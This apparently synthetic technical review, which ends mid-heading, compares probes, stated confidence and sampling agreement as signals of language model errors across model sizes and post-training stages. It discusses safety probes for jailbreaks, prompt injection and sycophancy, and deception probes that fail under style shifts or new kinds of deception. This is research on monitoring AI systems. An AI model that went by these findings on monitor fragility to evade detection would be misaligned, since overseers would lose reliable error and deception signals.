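# How Model Size and Post-Training Change Three Signals of Language Model Error: Probes, Stated Confidence and Sampling Agreement

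## The three error signals and how their reliability is compared

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Its wrong answers, usually called hallucinations, are as fluent as its right ones. Nobody can check every answer by hand, so researchers have built scores that rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. They mostly study three kinds. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Stated confidence is what the model reports when a user asks how sure it is. Sampling agreement is how much several answers to the same question agree in meaning. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods similarly, with scores computed from token probabilities as a fourth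 family.

Developers keep building larger models and putting each one through several more rounds of training after the initial one. One hypothesis is that these changes leave the internal signal largely unchanged but shift the two signals that come from the model's output. Testing this requires access to a model's activations, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to about 70 billion parameters. Closed commercial models are included only in studies that can work from the text they produce.

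### One question, three signals

A model asked "What is the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica?" might answer −88.3 °C. The reference answer is −89.2 °C, recorded at Vostok station in 1983.

To build a probe, a researcher uses the fact that each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. The researcher picks a layer and a token, often the last token of the question, and copies out the hidden state h. After doing this for several hundred questions with gradable answers, the researcher fits a logistic regression:

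P(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

The fitted weights are w and b, and σ maps the result to the range 0 to 1. For the Antarctic question, the output might be 0.7. The language model does not change.

Studies differ in where they read h and in the label the probe predicts. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reads h at the end of the question, before any answer exists, while *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reads it at the answer. The probe in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) predicts whether ten sampled answers will disagree, not whether an answer is wrong. Probe accuracies reported in different papers can therefore measure different things.

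Stated confidence needs only a prompt. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, ask for a short analysis, an answer and a line headed "Confidence (0-100)", then extract the number. The Antarctic question is an example from Shorinwa and colleagues, in which the model gives a wrong answer and, when asked, claims to be 100% confident. Training models to state their confidence goes back to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), which compared the stated figure with two others computed from token probabilities. Some studies use the wording of a response instead of a number. Tao and colleagues, for example, also had a second model score the hedging ("probably", "might") in each response.

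Stated confidence depends heavily on the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues asked five models for their confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between passing and answering with a penalty for errors. Scores from different formats barely correlated (a rank correlation of 0.25 at best), and 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or above. A reported figure for stated confidence therefore describes a model under a particular prompt.

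For sampling agreement, the researcher asks the same question ten times with some randomness switched on. Suppose six samples give −88.3 °C (two of them in Fahrenheit), three give −89.2 °C and one gives −80 °C. The procedure of Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, puts two answers in the same group when each implies the other in the context of the question, a judgement they delegate to another language model. Semantic entropy is then the entropy of the groups:

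SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

In the full version, p(c) comes from the token probabilities of the answers in group c. A simpler version, which performs about as well, uses the share of samples in each group. Here the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so SE = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.3. Grouping the answers takes judgement. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' cases, the method separated answers with a full date from answers with only the year, and so overstated the uncertainty. The score also cannot detect a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that has the same meaning in every sample, because its entropy is zero.

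Researchers often use two related scores in place of these three signals. Token confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores the cube root of 0.36, about 0.71. Token confidence mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the phrasing, a problem semantic entropy was meant to fix. P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). It is the probability a model gives to "(A)" when it is shown its own proposed answer and asked whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False.

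P(True) doesn't fit neatly into any of the three signals. It resembles self-report, but the number is taken from the model's output distribution, not its text. Many versions also use sampling information. Kadavath and colleagues got better results by first showing the model several of its other samples, and Farquhar and colleagues list every sampled answer in the prompt. Findings about P(True) are therefore only indirect evidence about stated confidence.

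### Four checkpoints of one model

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at some stage of training, and four stages matter here. The base checkpoint comes from pretraining on a huge body of text. It predicts the next token well but has no particular habit of answering questions. The instruction-tuned checkpoint has been trained on requests paired with good responses, so it answers where the base model might continue the text. The preference-tuned checkpoint has been trained further on comparisons between responses, which raises the probability of the responses people prefer. This training uses either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs directly. The reasoning checkpoint has been trained on long worked solutions, or with rewards for answers that a program can verify, and it writes out extended reasoning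 before it answers.

Preference tuning can affect any signal that depends on a model's probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) explains that pretraining matches probabilities to how often each possible answer occurs, whereas RLHF shifts probability towards the most preferred answers.

Published comparisons rarely isolate one stage of post-training. In Tao and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3 models, an open-weight family from Alibaba, the "Instruct" variant has had both instruction tuning and DPO, and the "Think" variant is a mode that the user switches on. The prompts can also differ. Ghosh and colleagues gave their instruction-tuned models chat-formatted prompts and their base model plain text. The base model used essentially two of the five confidence labels, so they had to abandon that comparison.

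### Scoring a signal

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspect score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence scores are from actual accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Tao and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Tian and colleagues square the gaps. On the same 842 answers, the probe in Ghosh and colleagues' study has an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten, so a difference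 of 0.01 or 0.02 between papers means little.

ECE has a worse defect. Tian and colleagues point out that a system which guesses at random between two options, and always reports 50% confidence, has a perfect ECE and is no use for finding errors. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), does register this. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it splits into three parts:

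Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap averaged over the bins, and lower is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is large when the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so it does not depend on the signal.

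An invented example with eight answers shows how the measures can differ. Sampling agreement here is the share of ten samples that match the model's answer.

| Answer | Correct? | Stated confidence | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 3 | yes | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 5 | no | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 6 | no | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 7 | no | 0.25 | 0.4 |
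| 8 | no | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Stated confidence is perfectly calibrated because three of the four answers at 0.75 are correct, as is one of the four at 0.25. Sampling agreement is badly calibrated because half the answers at 0.8 and all of those at 0.4 are wrong. AUROC depends on how each signal orders the 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Stated confidence orders nine pairs correctly and ties on six, while sampling agreement orders fifteen correctly and ties on one.

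| Measure | Stated confidence | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.225 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0825 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1875 | 0.145 |

Anyone with enough graded answers can repair the calibration. Mapping 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.4 to 0 reduces the ECE of sampling agreement to zero and its Brier score to 0.0625. But no remapping that keeps the order of the scores will raise the AUROC of stated confidence. AUROC and resolution therefore matter more than ECE for comparing how well the signals find errors. ECE matters most to someone who wants to use the raw score as a probability.

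Real data often resemble the toy case. Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had lower ECE, while sampling agreement had higher resolution. Across the 80 models in Tao and colleagues' study, ECE and AUROC were nearly uncorrelated for hedging language. The "AUC" in Tian and colleagues' tables is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, not AUROC. It rises when the model gets more questions right, even if the signal is no better.

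### Why two models are hard to compare

All of this works for a single model, but *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) states that AUCs for detecting errors "cannot be directly compared between different models". Models get different questions wrong, so each model's AUC measures how well the signal separates a different set of errors from correct answers.

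Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and its samples all agree on each right answer. Of its 60 errors, 40 concern obscure facts, on which its samples disagree, and 20 are popular misconceptions, which it repeats in every sample. Sampling agreement perfectly separates the 40 errors on obscure facts from the right answers but ties on the misconceptions, so its AUROC is (40 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 60, or 0.83. If a larger model learns the 40 obscure facts but keeps the misconceptions, AUROC drops to 0.5 because the model no longer makes the errors that were easy to catch. Nothing has changed on the other 20 questions, so comparing only the two AUROCs would wrongly suggest that sampling agreement fails in larger models.

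The Brier score has the opposite bias at low accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found that it did not improve with model size on code-writing tasks, because the small models' programs were almost always wrong, which made a low score easy to get. The maximum resolution also depends on accuracy, and is 0.25 at 50% accuracy but 0.09 at 90%.

The set of scored answers can also differ. Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of responses on average because they could not extract an answer or a confidence, and for the smallest Qwen3 model they excluded up to 5,000 of 12,032. Hedging language reached an AUROC of 0.763 on that model and 0.705 on the 32-billion-parameter one. They attribute the small models' good results to malformed responses, which the judging model marked as uncertain and which were mostly wrong.

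*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) defends AUROC against the charge that it simply rewards inaccurate models. Across 523 image classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate. This is good evidence against a systematic bias, at least for image classifiers. But it does not show that AUROC is comparable between any two particular models, which a study of how a signal changes from one checkpoint to the next requires.

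One remedy is to use the same set of questions for every comparison. This is easy within a single model. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, compared their three signals on the 842 questions for which all three were available. Between two models, the labels also have to match, so a researcher would keep only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Ashuach and colleagues found that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from three developers agree in this way on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so most questions would remain. However, this filter discards the questions that only one model gets right.

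Ashuach and colleagues tested whether a probe on a model's own hidden states predicts that model's errors better than a probe on another model's states for the same question. On the full test sets it mostly did not. Where the two models disagreed, the probe on the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. Much of what a probe picks up, then, is how hard the question is, which other models' states also reflect. This matters for the hypothesis that internal signals are stable, because a probe that mostly measures difficulty will look stable from one checkpoint to the next simply because the questions have not changed.

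The other remedy is a text-only baseline, a simple classifier trained on the wording of the question alone. It commonly uses TF-IDF features, which weight each word by how often it occurs in the question and how rare it is elsewhere. Because the researcher refits the baseline to each model's errors, comparing the probe's margin over it is fairer than comparing raw AUROC. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the probe at the first informative layer failed to beat this baseline in 9 of 11 factual-recall settings. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how this can happen. If a benchmark mixes easy older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends, a classifier that detects "2025" in the question will predict errors very well. The paper counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats the text-only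 baseline, and notes that most probing studies omit this check.

A probe's advantage is smaller over a stronger baseline. Li and colleagues built a baseline from the question, the answer text, token scores and sampling statistics, then measured how much AUROC rose when they added hidden states, using one model of 7 billion parameters and one of 8 billion. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060, and the larger gain fell to 0.039 once the baseline also included the full response. On a task of recalling catalogue identifiers, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for one of the models on that task, and gains this close to the maximum are weak evidence about the probe.

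A stricter control compares two answers to the same question, because a baseline that reads only the question must score them equally. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this control on a model that runs its layers repeatedly. A baseline with question features predicted correctness across questions about as well as the hidden states did, but the hidden states still carried information about correctness when comparing two answers to the same question.

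## Probes as models grow

How much a probe improves with model size depends on what it has to detect. As models grow, probes get steadily better at telling true statements from false ones when the model didn't write the statements. There is less evidence on how well probes detect a model's own mistakes as it grows, and the results are mixed.

### Probe error and model size

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models with 0.5 billion (0.5B) to 72 billion (72B) parameters. Seven of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which covers the whole range. The remaining 13 are from four other open-weight families: Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma-4, Mistral's Ministral-3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo-3.

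The study uses its own test data because the wording of examples in existing benchmarks reveals their labels. On 14 publicly available safety datasets, a classifier that only counts words had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. The new examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In the Truth task, for example, a template turns a database entry into "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and the false version ends in "United States Marine Corps". The wording still reveals some labels, and a text classifier reaches AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.61 on two of the kinds of fact in the test set.

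The study compared two probe designs. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one layer's hidden state at the final token of the prompt. The CC++ probe, which comes from Anthropic's work on blocking harmful requests, reads every layer at every token, smooths the token scores and takes the highest. On the 7B Qwen2.5 model, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the CC++ probe has 100,352.

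Wu and Wei measure probe error, E = 1 − AUROC. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so its gains shrink as a probe approaches the limit, even if the probe keeps removing the same share of its remaining error. With a million labelled examples, the error of the CC++ probe on Truth fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. The fall follows a power law:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error the law gives for a 1B model, and α sets how fast the error falls. For Qwen2.5, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.86. Moving from a 7B to a 70B model gives:

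E(7) = 0.147 × 7^(−0.216) = 0.097

E(70) = 0.147 × 70^(−0.216) = 0.059

The probe's AUROC rises from 0.903 at 7B to 0.941 at 70B. Out of a thousand pairs of one true and one false statement, it would put about 97 in the wrong order at 7B and 59 at 70B. A gain of only 0.04 in AUROC therefore means 39% fewer errors.

Other families have different exponents. The last column shows how a tenfold increase in size would change the CC++ probe's error, although only Qwen2.5 covers that range up to 70B.

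| Family | Models probed | α, CC++ | α, last-token | Error multiplied by, per tenfold growth (CC++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, up to 9B | 0.405 | 0.468 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-4 | 4, up to 31B | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, up to 72B | 0.216 | 0.279 | 0.61 |
| OLMo-3 | 2, up to 32B | 0.174 | 0.288 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3 | 3, up to 14B | 0.104 | 0.055 | 0.79 |

An exponent estimated from two or three models is unreliable. When Wu and Wei refitted the law to neighbouring pairs of Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so for one pair the probe got slightly worse with size. The estimates settled between 0.17 and 0.25 once the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest. Most other studies of model size compare only a few models, so this problem may affect them too.

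The overall trend is still solid. Laws fitted to the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models predicted the error at 32B and 72B to within 0.02 in 15 of 22 cases. Assuming no improvement after 3B gave predictions that close in 5 of the 22. The law also holds for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, where the last-token probe has an exponent of 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the base models with the same number of labels.

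The law is an extrapolation above 72B parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, it is also unclear whether N should be the total or the active parameter count. The Qwen3.5 model with 35B parameters, about 3B of them active at a time, had a last-token error of 0.044. The fitted line for Qwen3.5 gives 0.028 at 35B parameters and 0.089 at 3B, so the measured error falls between the two.

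### Larger models need fewer labels

The power law describes probes trained on a million examples. Studies of a model's own errors usually have a few thousand graded answers at most, so the second law, which adds the number of labels D, is closer to their situation:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As labels accumulate, the error falls towards a floor, E(N), and does so faster in larger models because D is multiplied by √N. For the CC++ probe on Truth in Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400. When each model is fitted separately, the error gets halfway from 0.5 to the floor with about 8,200 labels for the 0.5B model and 240 for the 72B model.

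With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.68 at 7B and 0.81 at 70B. This gain of 0.13 is more than three times the gain with unlimited labels. These figures are rough because the formula's predictions differ from the Qwen2.5 measurements by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at worst. But the measurements show the same pattern, with probes needing 6,200 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.80 at 7B and 480 at 72B.

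A small study can therefore find that probes work much better on a large model, even though most of the difference comes from how quickly the probe learns. The square root is only approximate. When Wu and Wei let the exponent on N vary for the CC++ probe on Truth, it ranged from 0.11 in Ministral-3 to 0.64 in Qwen3.5. The last-token probe also needs an extra constant, because its error falls more gradually as labels are added.

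### What the six tasks measure

Both laws hold on all six of Wu and Wei's tasks, with different constants. These are the size exponents for the CC++ probe on Qwen2.5:

| Task | What the probe has to detect | α |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | A request for something harmful | 0.412 |
| Sycophancy | An assistant agreeing with a user's false claim | 0.411 |
| Truth | A false statement | 0.216 |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request wrapped in text meant to defeat safeguards | 0.207 |
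| Prompt injection | A harmful request hidden in data that an AI agent reads | 0.189 |
| Policy violation | Content that breaks a given rule | 0.162 |

Across all 30 combinations of task and family, error fell as models grew, with both probe designs.

None of the tasks uses an answer written by the model being probed. The Truth statements come from templates. Anthropic's Claude wrote the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. The Policy violation task includes responses written by language models, but they come from existing moderation datasets and are the same for every model probed. The Sycophancy task comes closest to a model's own error, because an assistant endorses a false claim. But the user makes the claim, and the endorsement is a fixed line such as "Yes, that's right."

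Because every model is tested on the same 36,000 examples with the same labels, differences in AUROC between models are not caused by different sets of errors. But a probe's error can fall because a larger model knows more facts. A larger model that has learned about Bruce Darnell's military service can represent the two statements about him differently in a useful way, while a model without that information cannot. The larger model will probably also answer correctly when asked which branch he served in, so that question is no longer among its errors. The Truth result therefore doesn't show whether the remaining errors are any easier for a probe to detect.

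### A model's own answers

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on this kind of error. The model being studied answered each question once, GPT-4o compared the answer with a reference, and a small neural network learned to predict GPT-4o's verdict from the hidden states of a middle layer. They compared detectors for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models at 7B, 14B and 32B on two benchmarks. As model size increased, AUROC stayed about the same on WebQuestions, which has short questions about people, places and other entities, but rose on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on professional and academic subjects.

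They also report that the area under the rejection-accuracy curve on MMLU-Pro rises by 12.7 points from 7B to 32B. Like the AUC in Tian and colleagues' tables, this measure rises with the model's accuracy, so the gain is weak evidence that the detector improved.

At 7B, the detector's AUROC on WebQuestions was 0.877 when it could read the answer as well as the question, so its error was 0.123. The power law with the Truth exponent of 0.216 predicts an error of 0.089 at 32B, or an AUROC of 0.911. That gain of 0.034 should be visible, but Bhatnagar and colleagues call the AUROC stable. They tested only three sizes over less than a fivefold range, though, and Wu and Wei's own exponents were unreliable under those conditions. Wu and Wei's three-model fits went as low as 0.10, which would mean a gain of under 0.02. The WebQuestions result is therefore weak evidence against a size law for a model's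 own errors, and the MMLU-Pro result is weak evidence for one.

Bhatnagar and colleagues expect their detector to work even better on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Their results on WebQuestions do not support this. They did not restrict the comparison to questions that all three models get right or all get wrong, so changes in which questions the models get wrong could explain either result.

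### Tool calls

Some language models act by writing tool calls, which name a function and its arguments for a program to run. If the model invents a function or gives a wrong argument, the error can do damage before anyone has read the call.

Researchers have built two main kinds of detectors that use a model's internals to find these errors. One is a classifier on hidden states. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) reads these states from the same pass that generates the tool call. The other uses attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) treats these weights as a network and computes statistics of how well connected it is, without any training.

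*Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (2026) compares the two approaches on seven models from 1B to 14B, with the same data and labels throughout. The best detector changed with size, and then changed back:

| Model size | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | Probe on attention, all layers | 0.957 (hidden-state probe: 0.947) |
| 8B | SpRich, which combines measurements along the sequence of layers | 0.888 |
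| 14B | Probe on attention, all layers | 0.917 (against 0.882) |

The lead at 3B is only 0.01 and could easily be noise. The drop in the best score from 0.957 at 3B to 0.888 at 8B is harder to dismiss, and it doesn't fit a steadily falling error curve. The paper explains that information about errors spreads out over the 32 layers of the 8B model and becomes concentrated again at 14B. But the models differed in more than size. The paper recommends choosing a detector by the model's depth and type of attention, so the apparent effect of size may be partly an effect of architecture. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) also reports that the success of linear probes on tool-calling errors is associated with model size, and equally with the layer and the kind of post-training.

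On tool calls, signals read from the output did much worse than either internal approach at every size tested. Token probabilities and agreement among five samples had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.62 across the seven models, little better than guessing, and sampling takes five times as much computation. The best internal signal varied.

### Deception probes and changes of style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found what looks like the reverse of a size law in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models at 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B. A system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the conversation) told each model to answer either honestly or falsely, and he trained linear probes to tell the two apart. He then tested the same probes on honest and false answers in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and robotic.

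| Test | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Eight other styles, average | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Eight other styles, second experiment | – | 0.91 | – | 0.92 |
| Trained on four extra styles, tested on the other four | – | 0.979 | – | 0.983 |

In neutral style, the probes are close to perfect at every model size, so they have little room to improve. In the other styles, robustness peaks at 4B, and at 27B the probe does no better than guessing.

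When Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data, the probe recovered on the four styles left out of training, equally well at 4B and 27B. He concludes that the collapse came from narrow training data. The neutral examples contained incidental differences in style between honest and false answers, and the probe learned to use them. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, so the instructions erase more of those differences.

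The choice of layer also matters, perhaps more. Like the first experiment, the second included a probe trained only on neutral examples. At 27B, this probe read layer 34 instead of layer 27, and its average over the eight styles was 0.92, up from 0.485. Most of the collapse therefore disappeared without adding other styles to the training data. The 4B average also rose, from 0.759 to 0.91. In the second experiment, style reduced performance about equally at 4B and 27B, with no sign that probes become more fragile as models grow.

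The best layer to probe varies between models. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the best layer for detecting hallucinations was 9% of the way through GPT-2 Small, 25% through Pythia-6.9B and 85% through Qwen2.5-7B. A study that probes a poor layer in one of its models can easily produce a trend that has nothing to do with size.

It is also doubtful that Kumar's probes detect false answers. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions. The probes scored these answers as highly as real lies, so they may be detecting the deceptive prompt, which is absent when a model makes an ordinary mistake.

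Probes on larger models remain fragile when the kind of deception changes. A probe trained on role-played deception and tested on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs scored 0.85 at 4B but 0.22 at 27B, far worse than guessing. Transfer between kinds of deception was also worse on average at 27B than at 12B, and retraining the probes at the best layer for the new kind did not fix it. Adding more styles to the training data would not obviously help, since the problem is a change in the kind of deception. In contrast, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* reports that probes on middle layers generalised to kinds of tool-call error they had not been trained on, but it does not establish whether this ability grows or shrinks with model size.

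### Explanations for the improvement

The simplest explanation for the Truth result is that larger models know more facts. The Sycophancy task partly tests this, because Wu and Wei built it only from facts for which the smallest Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned model had judged both the true and the false version correctly. Error still fell with size on this task, with an exponent nearly twice as large as on Truth. This suggests that larger models also represent falsehood more clearly for facts that a small model knows. But a model answering yes or no at random would pass the filter on one pair in four, so the small model probably did not know some of these facts.

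A second explanation is that larger models encode the same information more linearly, so a linear probe can read it more easily. If so, a more flexible classifier should recover that information from small models. But when Wu and Wei replaced the linear probe with a small neural network on 13 base models, AUROC changed by −0.001 on average. At a single layer and token, small models do not seem to contain much information that a linear probe misses.

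The CC++ probe, which reads all layers and tokens, beat the last-token probe by 0.08 on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. In the larger models, nearly everything CC++ could use was already available at one token in one layer, which probably explains part of the last-token probe's improvement with model size.

Larger models also have longer hidden states, from 896 numbers per token in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 8,192 in the largest. Across families, this width predicts probe error about as well as the number of parameters does. However, probe error can fall without extra width. The 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models have the same width, yet on all six tasks the 32B model needed fewer labels to bring the CC++ probe's error down to 0.10. OLMo-3 7B has the same width throughout pretraining, but through longer training alone its last-token error on Truth fell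 from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released base model. The number of layers is not the cause either. In three pairs of models with equal numbers of layers, the larger model's CC++ error was lower by as much as the size law predicts.

Bhatnagar and colleagues conjecture that larger models do more internal computation that never reaches the text, so the gap between hidden states and output widens with size. They did not test this. A test would measure how much better the probe does than signals read from the output at each model size, but they ran the size comparison only on their own detector.

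### Explanations for the fragility

The usual explanation for probes' fragility in larger models is that features for style and truth become entangled, so that a change in one disturbs the other. Kumar tested this by retraining probes on extra styles. If these features shared the same directions in the hidden state, no linear probe could separate them, however varied its training data. The retrained probes did separate them at both 4B and 27B, so he rejects the explanation. His evidence comes from two sizes of one model family, and from deception that a system prompt had asked for.

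None of these studies ran the same test on probes trained to find a model's own wrong answers. That would require grading answers to the same questions in several styles, from models of several sizes, and choosing the probe's layer separately for each model.

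## Sampling agreement as models grow

Sampling agreement can flag an error only if the model's answers vary from sample to sample. Larger models make fewer errors that vary, but they still give the same wrong answer to some questions every time. As models grow, agreement can therefore become a worse guide to their errors overall, even if it still catches the varying ones as well as before.

### The assumption behind the signal

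Semantic entropy is based on the idea that a model has to guess when it hasn't learned a fact, so its answers differ from sample to sample, whereas it gives the same answer each time when it has learned the fact. Agreement between samples is therefore evidence that the answer is right.

Sampling agreement fails as a signal of error when a model has learned something false. The TruthfulQA benchmark covers common misconceptions, which models pick up from their training text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) computed semantic entropy from five samples per question on this benchmark. Entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, a small gap given how widely the scores varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92.

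Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined such errors in a way that lets researchers count them. They took the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most likely token, and sampled 15 more answers. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They compared meanings as Farquhar and colleagues did.

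This is a strict test. If each sample gives the wrong answer with probability p, all 15 give it with probability p^15, so p has to be about 0.955 for an even chance of unanimity. But p depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1 the model draws from its own distribution, and lower values favour the likeliest tokens. Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.82 on a one-word wrong answer and 0.18 on one alternative. At temperature 1, all 15 samples give the wrong answer about 5% of the time. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them:

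p = 0.82² / (0.82² + 0.18²) = 0.954

At the lower temperature, all 15 samples from the same model agree about half the time. *HACK* (2025) found this effect in Mistral models, which made more high-certainty errors at temperature 0.5 than at 1. The number of self-consistent errors therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model.

### Which errors remain in larger models

Tan and colleagues counted both types of error in nine instruction-tuned models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B) and four from Meta's Llama family (1B, 3B, 8B and 70B). The models answered general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and school science questions from SciQ. Llama-3.1-70B graded the answers against the references, and a manual check of 300 grades found one mistake.

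Inconsistent errors fell markedly as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly, so the self-consistent share of all errors must have risen. Tan and colleagues plot their counts without listing them, so the numbers in this example are invented. If a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors, 14% of its errors are self-consistent. If a larger model makes 100 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors, the share is 33%.

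Other evidence on this trend is mixed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide, using eight samples per problem. With the reasoning mode of Qwen3 off, wrong answers coincided slightly less often at 32B than at 8B on all five benchmarks. The figure fell from 0.379 to 0.297 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.601 to 0.590 on MMLU-Pro. (Switching reasoning on raised it at both sizes.)

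This doesn't directly contradict Tan and colleagues, who count only unanimous failures. Althoubi averages over every problem with at least two wrong samples, including problems the model usually gets right. The tasks also differ. Slips in a calculation can lead to many different wrong numbers, while a false belief about who wrote a book leads to the same wrong name every time. The growth in self-consistent errors may therefore be specific to factual recall.

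*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, used web search to find unsupported claims in long answers from Qwen3 models, then measured the semantic entropy of those claims. Average entropy for the first false claim in a run fell from 0.365 at 0.6B to 0.255 at 8B. For false claims that directly followed another false claim, it fell from 0.264 to 0.167. Larger models thus varied less when they were wrong. But the comparison covers only false claims, and if entropy fell just as much on true claims, it would separate true from false as well as before.

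A possible cause is that larger instruction-tuned models put more probability on a single answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong answers where the model had also given a probability of at least 0.2 to words that begin the right answer. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 at 0.8B to 0.57 at 72B, and in Llama models from 0.33 at 1B to 0.49 at 70B. Two samples both start with a given token about 10% of the time if its probability is 0.31, and about 32% of the time if it is 0.57.

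These errors are not self-consistent, because with a probability of 0.2 on the right answer's opening words, 15 samples at temperature 1 would almost always include one that starts correctly. The study does support a general sharpening of the output distribution, which would also make unanimous errors more common. In base models of the same sizes, the wrong token's probability stayed near 0.30. Tan and colleagues tested no base models, so their trend may come from size and instruction tuning together. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning can make a model's samples even less varied.

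### Each signal on each type of error

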